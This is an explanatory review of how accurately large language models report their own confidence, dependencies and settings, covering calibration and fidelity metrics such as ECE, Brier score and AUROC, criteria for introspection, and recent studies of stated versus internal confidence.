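# How accurately AI models report their own confidence, dependencies and operating conditions, and what it costs to expose those reports

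## What a model can report about itself, and how to test the report

A large language model is a program that continues text. People often ask it about itself, including how sure it is of an answer, what the answer depended on, and what settings it is running under. Its reply to such a question is a self-report. Commercial services often withhold the probabilities the model computed while producing an answer, so a person, or software acting on the output, has only the text to judge whether to trust it.

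Most of the tools for testing self-reports are older than the models. Researchers still score probability forecasts with a method Glenn Brier published in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. Philosophers have long argued over what a person knows about their own mind that an observer cannot know. Interpretability research, which examines and alters a model's computations, is newer.

Developers seldom publish the results of such tests. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public documentation for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of the documents include results on dozens of benchmarks, but none includes a figure for how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

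### From text to probabilities

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in sequence. The numbers at a given layer and token position are the model's activations there. Within the layers, attention lets each position use the activations at earlier positions but not later ones. After the last layer, a final step turns the activations at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

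A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and τ is the sampling temperature, which the operator sets. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 concentrates probability on "all", giving 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02, while a temperature of 10 makes the probabilities nearly equal, between 0.23 and 0.27. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token, repeating until the answer is complete.

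The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. If "Charles" has probability 0.9 and "Darwin" after it has 0.95, then "Charles Darwin" has about 0.86. The product tends to shrink as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. They also tend to work with logprobs, the logarithms of token probabilities, because they can be added instead of multiplied.

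### Why a statement of confidence is ordinary text

Suppose the user now asks how sure the model is, as a percentage, that Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*. As before, the model computes activations for the text so far and logits for the next token, and the program draws, say, "90", but no step looks up the 0.86. The token "90" also has its own probability, which is different from the model's probability for the answer. It might be 0.4, with slightly lower probabilities for "95" and "80".

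A stated confidence is one draw from a distribution, so another run might produce a different number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a method that avoids this variation. The model states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, each standing for the middle of a ten-point range (8 means 85%), and the method averages the values of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. A model that puts 0.6 on the digit 8, 0.3 on 9 and 0.1 on 5 gets a confidence of 85%, whichever digit it writes.

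*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, concludes from this that models have learned how people express confidence, which does not indicate how often those people are right. The mechanism does not justify so strong a conclusion. When the model writes "90", attention gives it access to the activations at earlier positions, including those that produced the answer. Those activations may well contain information about how much more probable "Charles" was than the alternatives, but only tests can show whether training has taught the model to use it.

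The architecture sometimes settles whether a model can detect a setting directly. Temperature is applied only when the program rescales the logits, after the last layer, so no activation in that run contains it. The model can only infer its temperature from the text it has generated, unless the operator included the setting in the prompt.

### What the reports are about

The most familiar kind of report is one of confidence, as when a model answers "1648" and adds that it is 80% sure. Models also convey confidence by hedging or declining to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against treating these signals as interchangeable with a stated number or a token probability, because any one of them can be well calibrated while another is not.

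A report of dependencies describes what shaped the model's output. For example, a model might choose between two washing machines and then report that price counted twice as much as noise. The actual weight on price is harder to measure, because no single number inside the model is labelled as that weight. Researchers have to estimate it from many choices, or change an input and see how the output changes.

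A report of operating conditions describes how someone is running the model. For example, a model might write a sentence about elephants and then state that its temperature is high. The operator can easily check this in the configuration.

### Four standards

A model's report about itself can be good in one respect and worthless in another, and much confusion in this field comes from mistaking one kind of success for another.

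Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and the rate at which its answers are correct. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. In symbols, P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer, and it applies only to reports of confidence.

Fidelity is agreement between a report and the internal variable it describes, whether or not the model's answer is correct. A model that gives a wrong answer with a token probability of 0.95 and states 95% confidence has reported faithfully. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish association, in which stated and internal confidence rise and fall together from one question to the next, from magnitude agreement, in which the two are close in size.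 A model that always states more confidence than it has internally can show association without magnitude agreement. They also caution that token probability is itself often miscalibrated, so a stated confidence that matches it may still be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Terminology varies, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for fidelity.

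A confidence report is grounded if the internal variable it describes causes it. Suppose training has taught a model to write "95%" after every question about capital cities, and its token probabilities on those questions happen to be near 0.95. The report has fidelity, but it isn't grounded, because it would stay at 95% if the probability fell. Testing for grounding requires changing the internal variable. One method is activation patching, which Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate with a prompt about the Colosseum that the model completes with "Rome". When they replace the activations at one layer and position with those from the same place in a run on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the completion becomes "Paris". An experimenter can likewise alter the activations behind an answer and see whether the reported confidence changes.

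Privileged access is self-knowledge that an outsider could not get as reliably for the same effort. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. A hungry person knows they are hungry without looking in a mirror, while everyone else has to infer it from the person's face or words, or from a blood test. A model's report may be accurate and grounded without showing privileged access, if anyone who read the same transcript would reach the same conclusion.

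### Lindsey's criteria for introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic sets out four conditions that a report must meet to count as introspective. The conditions are probably easiest to understand through the paper's examples of reports that fail them.

- **Accuracy.** The description must be true. Models fail this when they claim knowledge they lack, or misdescribe the steps by which they did a calculation.
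- **Grounding.** The description must depend causally on the state that it describes. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" merely because training taught it the phrase. It would go on writing the phrase if its architecture were different.
- **Internality.** The causal path must run inside the model and not through text that it has already produced. A model that someone has manipulated into dwelling on a subject may recognise the obsession after a few sentences, but so would any reader.
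- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must represent the fact about its state before or while it puts that fact into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the stimulation supplies "love". The sentence is true and has an internal cause, yet nothing in the model need have registered the state before the word came out.

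Accuracy here is close to fidelity and does not depend on whether the model's answers about the world are right. The last condition has no counterpart among the four standards and is the hardest to test. Lindsey does not claim to have shown it directly. The experiments plant the activation pattern of a known concept in the model. They work around the difficulty by asking whether the model notices anything unusual, a question to which the planted concept cannot directly produce a "yes". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes the same approach, asking whether interference occurred and where in the text.

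A confidence score can be usable without meeting the last two conditions. If a model rereads its own answer, spots a weak step and lowers its stated confidence, the report fails the internality condition but is still useful. The conditions matter more when the report is supposed to reveal something the text does not, such as an aim or preference the model has not expressed.

### What an outsider could learn for the same computing cost

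Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan proposed a more permissive, "lightweight" definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). Under this definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the description. Their example was a model that inferred its sampling temperature from the style of a sentence it had just written.

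Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes the person and shows them the reading. The person correctly says that they have a fever. The fever indirectly caused the statement, but few people would call this introspection. Song and colleagues therefore define introspection in AI as a process that informs the system about its own internal states, where an outsider with no inside knowledge of the case could not learn the same thing as reliably with the same amount of computation or less.

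The definition requires only that the model have an advantage over an outside evaluator, so its reports need not be perfectly reliable. "Computational cost" means the amount of computation, so slower hardware does not increase it. Song and colleagues would also allow an exception for very low-level states, since a shortcut for reading the value of one neuron would not be introspection in any interesting sense. They compare the model with an outside evaluator because, if the evaluator can reach the same conclusion by the same method, the model's own report adds nothing. The temperature reports fail this test because models did no better on their own temperature than on that of other models.

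How strict the test is depends on which outsider the experimenter compares with the model. In *Looking Inward* (2025), Felix Binder and colleagues had one model predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model to predict the first from records of that behaviour. The first model predicted itself better, which they took as evidence of privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the first model may simply work out what it would answer and report a property of that answer. An outsider with only the prompt cannot do this, so the access is privileged, but the model doesn't need to represent its own states. Taken literally, the Song definition also allows comparison with a third party who simply asks the first model the hypothetical question and reads the reply. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged self-access,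 so it is not entirely clear how they would treat this case.

Aoki and colleagues define privileged access differently. They call a quantity privileged if the model can reliably recover it, because its internal states encode it, and an outsider who sees only the model's input and output text cannot. The two definitions differ on probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a variable from a model's activations. Once trained, a probe needs almost no computation beyond the run that produced the answer, whereas a written report requires a further run for each token. If the probe is as reliable as the report, the model has no privileged access under Song and colleagues' definition (leaving aside what it took to train the probe), but it may still have it under Aoki and colleagues' definition.

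The answer can also vary with the subject. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared predictions of whether a model's answer is correct, using either the model's own internal representations or those of other models. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own representations gave better predictions for factual knowledge but not for mathematics. So a test on one kind of question can't show whether a model knows itself in general.

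### Four ways to put a number on agreement

For answer i of N, cᵢ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, accₘ the share of them that are right and confₘ their average confidence. Zero is perfect. The result depends on how one draws the bins: if a wide bin holds some answers with confidence 0.2 too high and as many with confidence 0.2 too low, the errors cancel and the bin looks flawless. Ten bins of equal width are a common choice. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) adds a version with equal numbers of answers in each bin, as a check that the binning has not produced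 the result.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score decomposes into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution measures how much accuracy within each confidence group differs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers, so changing the reported confidence doesn't affect it.

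AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

An AUROC of 0.5 means random ranking, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a model that overstates every score by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because stated confidence is often poorly calibrated.

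All of these need an answer key. Correlation with an internal variable does not. If vᵢ is the internal variable for answer i, for instance its token probability, and bars mark averages, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σᵢ (cᵢ − c̄)(vᵢ − v̄) / √( Σᵢ (cᵢ − c̄)² × Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)² )

It runs from −1 to 1 and measures the association half of fidelity. Measuring the other half requires a distance, such as the average gap between cᵢ and vᵢ.

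### Ten questions, two models

Two imaginary models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A reports 60% confidence every time. Model B reports 95% confidence on five questions, where its token probability is 0.8, and gets four right. It reports 85% confidence on the other five, where its token probability is 0.4, and gets two right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 |
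| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Correlation with token probability | undefined | 1 |

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. Its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The correlation is undefined because the confidence is constant.

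For Model B, the gap is 0.15 in the upper group and 0.45 in the lower. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.30. The squared errors add up to 3.125, for a Brier score of 0.31. There are 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. Stated confidence always rises and falls with token probability, but it is too high by 0.30 on average. In the decomposition of the Brier score, both models start with an uncertainty of 0.24. Telling better answers from worse ones lowers Model B's score by 0.04, and overstatement raises it by 0.11.

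Model A scores better on ECE and the Brier score, but its confidence figures give no information about any single answer. They are useful for estimating totals. A manager who wants to know how many of a thousand similar answers will need correction would estimate 400 from Model A, but only 100 from Model B, whose average confidence is 90%. Model B is more useful for deciding which answers to check. An editor with time to check five of the ten answers would find three of the four errors by checking the five marked 85%. With Model A, the editor would have to pick at random and would find two on average. But taking Model B's numbers at face value is dangerous, because a program set to act on anything above 80% would accept all ten answers, including the four wrong ones.

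A builder can also correct Model B's scores. Given enough questions with known answers, the builder would find that answers scored 95% are right 80% of the time and answers scored 85% are right 40% of the time, and could relabel the scores to match. The ECE would fall to 0 and the Brier score to 0.20, while the AUROC would not change. Relabelling can't help Model A, because all its answers have the same score. In practice, ten questions would be far too few to work out the new labels. If one more answer in Model B's upper group had been wrong, its AUROC would have been 0.60.

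Both patterns occur in real models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six frontier models judge authors' ages from their writing. DeepSeek V4 stated nearly the same confidence each time, and that confidence barely predicted which answers were right. Across the whole dataset, stated confidence predicted which model had produced an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes something closer to Model B. It compares a forecasting model's stated probabilities with a probe on its activations. The two ranked forecasts about equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but the stated probabilities were less well calibrated (ECE 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe). When the model stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

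*CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together, and the ten questions show why an evaluation should report at least those three. A claim about fidelity also needs the correlation and the distance.

### The order of work

To test a model's self-report, a researcher must first specify the variable it describes. "How sure is the model?" is too vague to check, because it could refer to the probability of the answer's exact words, the probability of any wording with the same meaning, or how often the model would give that answer again. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces variation in a model's output to its input, its parameters, its token distributions and how the program samples from those distributions. A report may match only one of these sources.

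The next step is to measure that variable without relying on the report. For a multiple-choice answer, the token probability is enough. In free text it can mislead, because a split between "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" lowers the probability of each without reflecting any uncertainty about who wrote the book. Zhang and colleagues therefore use semantic entropy. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the probability is spread across the groups.

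The experimenter elicits the report only after these steps, then compares it with the measure and finally intervenes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) carried out the whole sequence for a report of dependencies, in this case a set of preferences. They trained a model to choose products on behalf of a hundred fictitious characters, each with random weights on five attributes such as price and noise. Because the weights were random, the model could not infer them from common sense, and the training examples never stated them in words. The researchers independently measured the weights the trained model was actually using by fitting a statistical model to its choices. They asked for the report in a separate conversation so that the model could not infer its preferences from its earlier choices.

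The comparison showed that good behaviour is not evidence of good reporting. Early in training, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reported weights correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later in the same run, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

Agreement of 0.83 still shows only fidelity. To test for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in whether their reports were accurate. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then compared the two profiles within each model. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. They then moved activations between the two tasks to check that the components they had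 identified had a causal effect. The similarity score separated the two groups without anyone reading the reports, but so far only for models trained on this one narrow task.

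## Checking stated confidence against correctness and internal probability

The results of calibration and fidelity tests depend heavily on how the researcher obtained the stated confidence figures, so this section covers the methods for obtaining them before the findings.

### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure a model's stated confidence is to ask for it, but the result can depend heavily on the scale the researcher chooses. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) reports a test of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 450 very short stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, it is not in the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue one. In 300 of the stories, the evidence left the answer open. When the model answered those in a sentence, it was wrongly certain 14% of the time,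 writing "is" where it should have written "might be". When the prompt offered "I don't know" as an answer, it was wrongly certain 27% of the time. When the prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5, it gave the top score, 5, in 80% of cases. The exact percentages may not carry over to other models, because the test used only one small model with its reasoning mode off, and the numeric version required a score without a written answer first.

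A confidence percentage that a model gives before attempting a problem estimates its chance of success, while one given afterwards estimates the chance that a particular answer is correct. Instead of asking for a percentage, some researchers use a second model to score how decisive the answer's wording is. In a hybrid method called P(True), researchers show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the token "true".

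Researchers can also read the token probability of the answer, where the provider exposes it. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), GPT is the only frontier family that has returned logprobs across several releases and still does. Claude never returned them, and Google withdrew them between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For multiple-choice answers, the researcher applies softmax to the logits of the option letters alone and reads the probability of the chosen letter. Free text requires more decisions. The researcher must choose between the probability of the answer's first token and the geometric mean of the probabilities of all its tokens, and must also decide what text comes before the answer when measuring.

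The remaining way is to sample several answers and see how far they agree. To form the groups for semantic entropy, researchers use a small language-inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another. Two answers go in the same group if each follows from the other. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers:

p(c | x) = Σ (over answers s in c) Πᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

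Here x is the prompt, c is a group and sᵢ is the i-th token of answer s. Semantic entropy is then the average negative logarithm over the |C| groups:

SE(x) ≈ −(1 / |C|) × Σₖ log p(Cₖ | x)

Suppose the samples are "Darwin", with probability 0.5, and "Charles Darwin", with probability 0.3. Counted as different answers, they give an entropy of 0.95, which suggests the model is unsure. Grouped as one answer, they have a combined probability of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.22. If the samples also include "Alfred Wallace", with probability 0.1, there are two groups and the entropy rises to 1.26.

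Entropy has no fixed upper limit, so a researcher can correlate it with stated confidence but can't put it directly into the formula for ECE. A simpler method measures the share of samples that agree with the answer, and needs no access to probabilities. Both methods take several runs per question. They measure how consistent the model's answers are, not how likely a particular answer is to be right, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time will score as highly confident.

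### Thirty models and ten tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared the stated and internal confidence of 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of the tasks had a fixed set of answers and two called for free text. Each model gave a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer. They tested whether these scores were associated with internal confidence, whether the two were similar in magnitude, and whether the scores were calibrated.

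On the tasks with fixed answers, the average correlation between stated confidence and token probability across individual questions was 0.135, which means that one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Averaging both figures within each combination of task, model and prompt before comparing them raised the correlation to 0.48. A chart of averages can therefore look reassuring even when stated confidence gives almost no information about any single answer.

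About half of the models were base models, trained only to continue text. The others had also been trained to respond to requests, a step called instruction tuning. Instruction tuning made stated confidence less calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191 for the base models, and widened the gap between the stated and internal figures. The correlation was slightly higher in the instruction-tuned models (0.172 against 0.118), but that difference could be due to chance.

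For the free-text tasks, Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per question and computed their semantic entropy. The results varied widely by task. For the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3, stated confidence correlated at 0.55 with negated entropy on trivia questions, but at only 0.01 on questions about a passage of text.

Much of the overall pattern comes from scores bunching together. If three answers have token probabilities of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4, and the model gives each of them 9 out of 10, the user cannot tell from the scores which answer was weakest. The smaller base models often behaved like this, with most of their scores around 8 or 10. In large instruction-tuned models, the token probabilities bunched together too, often close to 1, which left little variation for a stated score to follow. Newer models were not always better. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the standard deviation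 of the 14B base model's scores fell from 1.23 points to 0.71, and the average correlation across the two versions fell from 0.34 to 0.22.

In the study's regressions, however, more varied scores went with a higher correlation but also with a larger distance from token probability, so more spread doesn't solve the problem.

Prompts often include one or two worked examples with confidence scores to show the model the format, and these can make the model's own scores bunch together. Identical example scores caused bunching, and a very high example score pushed most of the model's scores to between 8 and 10. Two example scores that were close but different, such as 5 and 6, worked best.

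Zhang and colleagues also tried adding remarks that should have made no difference, on three models:

| Text added to the prompt | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism of earlier answers | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| An irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| An instruction to match the final-layer probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

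Even telling a model that its last answer was full of mistakes raised its confidence, as did a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The instruction to match the internal probabilities made no significant difference to either column, though it is the first thing many builders would try.

A noisy confidence score can still be useful when combined across many answers. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, the researchers sampled 16 answers per question and took a vote. Weighting each vote by the answer's stated confidence raised accuracy from 73% to 78%.

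### The same answer in a different prompt

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that whether stated confidence or token probability is the better guide to correctness depends on where the researcher reads the token probability.

The researchers ran five open models on each of four question-answering datasets, giving 20 combinations. Each model answered every question once and stated a probability that its answer was correct. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and measured the answer's token probability when different text came before it. In the bare context, the model saw only the question and the word "Answer:". In the original context, it saw the full prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability, up to the point where its guess began.

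The average token score for the same words was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the original one. The ranking of the answers also changed, so token probability's average AUROC was 0.568 in the bare context and 0.757 in the original, while stated confidence stayed at 0.702. A researcher would therefore conclude that stated confidence is better than token probability when using the bare context, but worse when using the original context.

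In the bare context, the two scores differed by an average of 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC. Changing the context moved this gap by 0.287 and 0.189, about as much as the gap itself. On each metric, the two scores swapped rank in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only statistically clear swaps. The shift also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Adding only a request for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, eliminated stated confidence's lead in AUROC. The likely reason is that a chat model given only a question tends to open with a full sentence, so it assigns the short answer "Charles Darwin" a low probability because of its style.

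This undermines any general claim that one score beats the other. Kim and Kang note that earlier comparisons reached conflicting conclusions and read token probabilities in different places, and that some did not say where. They conclude that no context for reading these probabilities is neutral. If a system scores its own answers to decide whether to show them, it makes sense to read the probability in the prompt that produced them. The problem is smaller for multiple-choice questions, where the AUROC gap changed by only 0.043 and the better score never switched, so it probably affects the classification results from Zhang and colleagues less.

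The largest comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. It compared token probability, the confidence number the model stated, and the decisiveness of the model's wording as scored by a second model. The wording score did best, by roughly 10% in both ECE and AUROC. But the paper averaged token probability over the whole response, including the reasoning, so that score partly measured how predictable the prose was. The second model also tended to mark a response as uncertain when the response ignored the instructions. In small models such responses were often wrong, which improved the wording score's AUROC without requiring any self-knowledge from the models being tested.

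Hsiao reports that when GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 graded other models' output, their stated confidence was more reliable than their logprobs on tasks where human graders disagree. The reverse was true for the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The two methods used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference. Hsiao also tested a prompt that warned the grading model it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue both sides before deciding. This cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%, but models from before 2025 lost accuracy under the same prompt.

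### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer in either the user's turn or the assistant's turn of a chat, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Six open models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

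The researchers tried all four options of each question in turn, so most of these "own" answers were ones the model would not have picked. Placing an answer in the assistant's turn was enough to raise the model's confidence in it. A model's confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged about 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and 135% to 243% in the user's.

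Kim and Kang found that models favored their own answers much less when the apparent speaker stayed the same. A model gave its own wrong answer only 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. More worryingly, it gave a correct answer just 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one. On one dataset, rewriting a correct answer in its standard form raised confidence by 0.114, about twice that gap.

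One remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking about it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method, without retraining. It takes little effort and is worth trying. But the two measures they used, ECE and the Brier score, can improve when an overconfident model simply lowers all its confidence scores, so a builder should check separately whether the scores get better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

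Their base models were also better calibrated than the instruction-tuned versions, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues. Tao and colleagues instead found that further training improved both ECE and AUROC. All three studies included Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. Unlike the other two studies, Tao and colleagues had the models reason briefly before answering. That may explain the different results, but confirming it would require testing both protocols on the same models.

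### Reasoning models and hedging

Longer reasoning seems to help calibration. Tao and colleagues found that reasoning modes cut the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. The effect is less clear for fidelity, the match between stated and internal confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the decisiveness of each step in a reasoning trace and compared it with internal measures of confidence. They also studied ordinary models that developers had trained on two million reasoning traces. After this training, a Llama model's written reasoning expressed more doubt, with no matching drop in internal confidence. On graduate-level science questions, its decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while an internal measure built from its final-layer activations and token probabilities rose slightly,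 from 0.84 to 0.89.

These results are compatible, because extra hedging can bring an overconfident model's words closer to its accuracy while taking them further from its internal probabilities. Prompts that had made ordinary models more faithful hardly improved the faithfulness of the reasoning models.

Hedging phrases are also difficult to check, because "probably" has no fixed value. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found that a model's internal confidence behind a given phrase shifts from task to task. The order of the phrases is somewhat more stable. So "almost certainly" may usually indicate more confidence than "possibly", but a table that converts a model's phrases into confidence levels on one task won't be reliable on another.

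### The newest models

Recent models range from good to very bad at stating their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, with no further gain at high effort. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these results don't rank the models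 on calibration alone.

If a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on one test, that doesn't guarantee a match on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values off images of charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% confidence on average and was right 84% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% confidence and Fable 5 only 89%. When the models had to search a folder of financial documents instead, they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

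Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Of the 87 that were valid and still open, it resolved nine (10%), although it had stated an average chance of 62%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

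The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would do well to start at the top of the list and ignore the percentages. However, the AUROC is based on only nine successes. The selection also exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat, because picking problems by their high estimates tends to pick those whose estimates are too high.

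### Is token probability the right yardstick?

A low correlation with token probability probably proves little, because token probability isn't the model's true uncertainty either. It can go from 0.149 to 0.732 when the preceding text changes, so it can't be a fixed fact about how sure a model is of an answer. Other internal measures don't resolve the problem, because results depend on which one is used. Gani and colleagues applied three to the same reasoning traces. Across whole traces, decisiveness of wording correlated at 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities but at only 0.10 with one based on resampling.

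Given this objection, we cannot say that stated confidence fails to report a single inner number, because there may be no such number. The correlation of 0.135 shows that stated confidence is a poor report of one variable, the probability of the chosen option under that prompt. A model could in principle draw on better evidence when it states its confidence. Bunching would also lower the correlation, even if the two figures had a common source. How the model arrives at its stated confidence is a separate question about its internal circuits.

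The findings about correctness don't depend on token probability. An ECE of 0.287, for example, comes from comparing stated confidence with an answer key. For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, the internal figure is best treated as a second predictor of correctness, to be tested against the answer key in the same way. Disagreement between the two can be useful, and Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging or resampling an answer when stated confidence is high and internal confidence is low.

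### Checking a new deployment

Published figures can't replace a test on the system in question, because scale, prompt, task and model version all change the result. A reasonable procedure follows.

1. Decide what the score is for, since good ranking is enough for choosing which answers to review but not for acting automatically above a threshold.
2. Collect questions from the real task, with known answers. When Zhang and colleagues resampled their data, about 94% of the estimates from 200 questions fell within 0.10 of the value from a larger pool. That is enough to spot a useless score but not to choose between two similar ones. Make sure there are plenty of wrong answers in the set, because AUROC depends on them.
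3. Freeze the full prompt, including any system message and example scores, along with the scale, the timing of the question, the model version and the rule for grading answers. Record them all.
4. Plot the stated scores before computing anything. If nearly all of them are 9 or 10, change the scale or the examples and start again.
5. Compute ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, with confidence intervals, and compare them with what a constant score equal to the overall accuracy would get.
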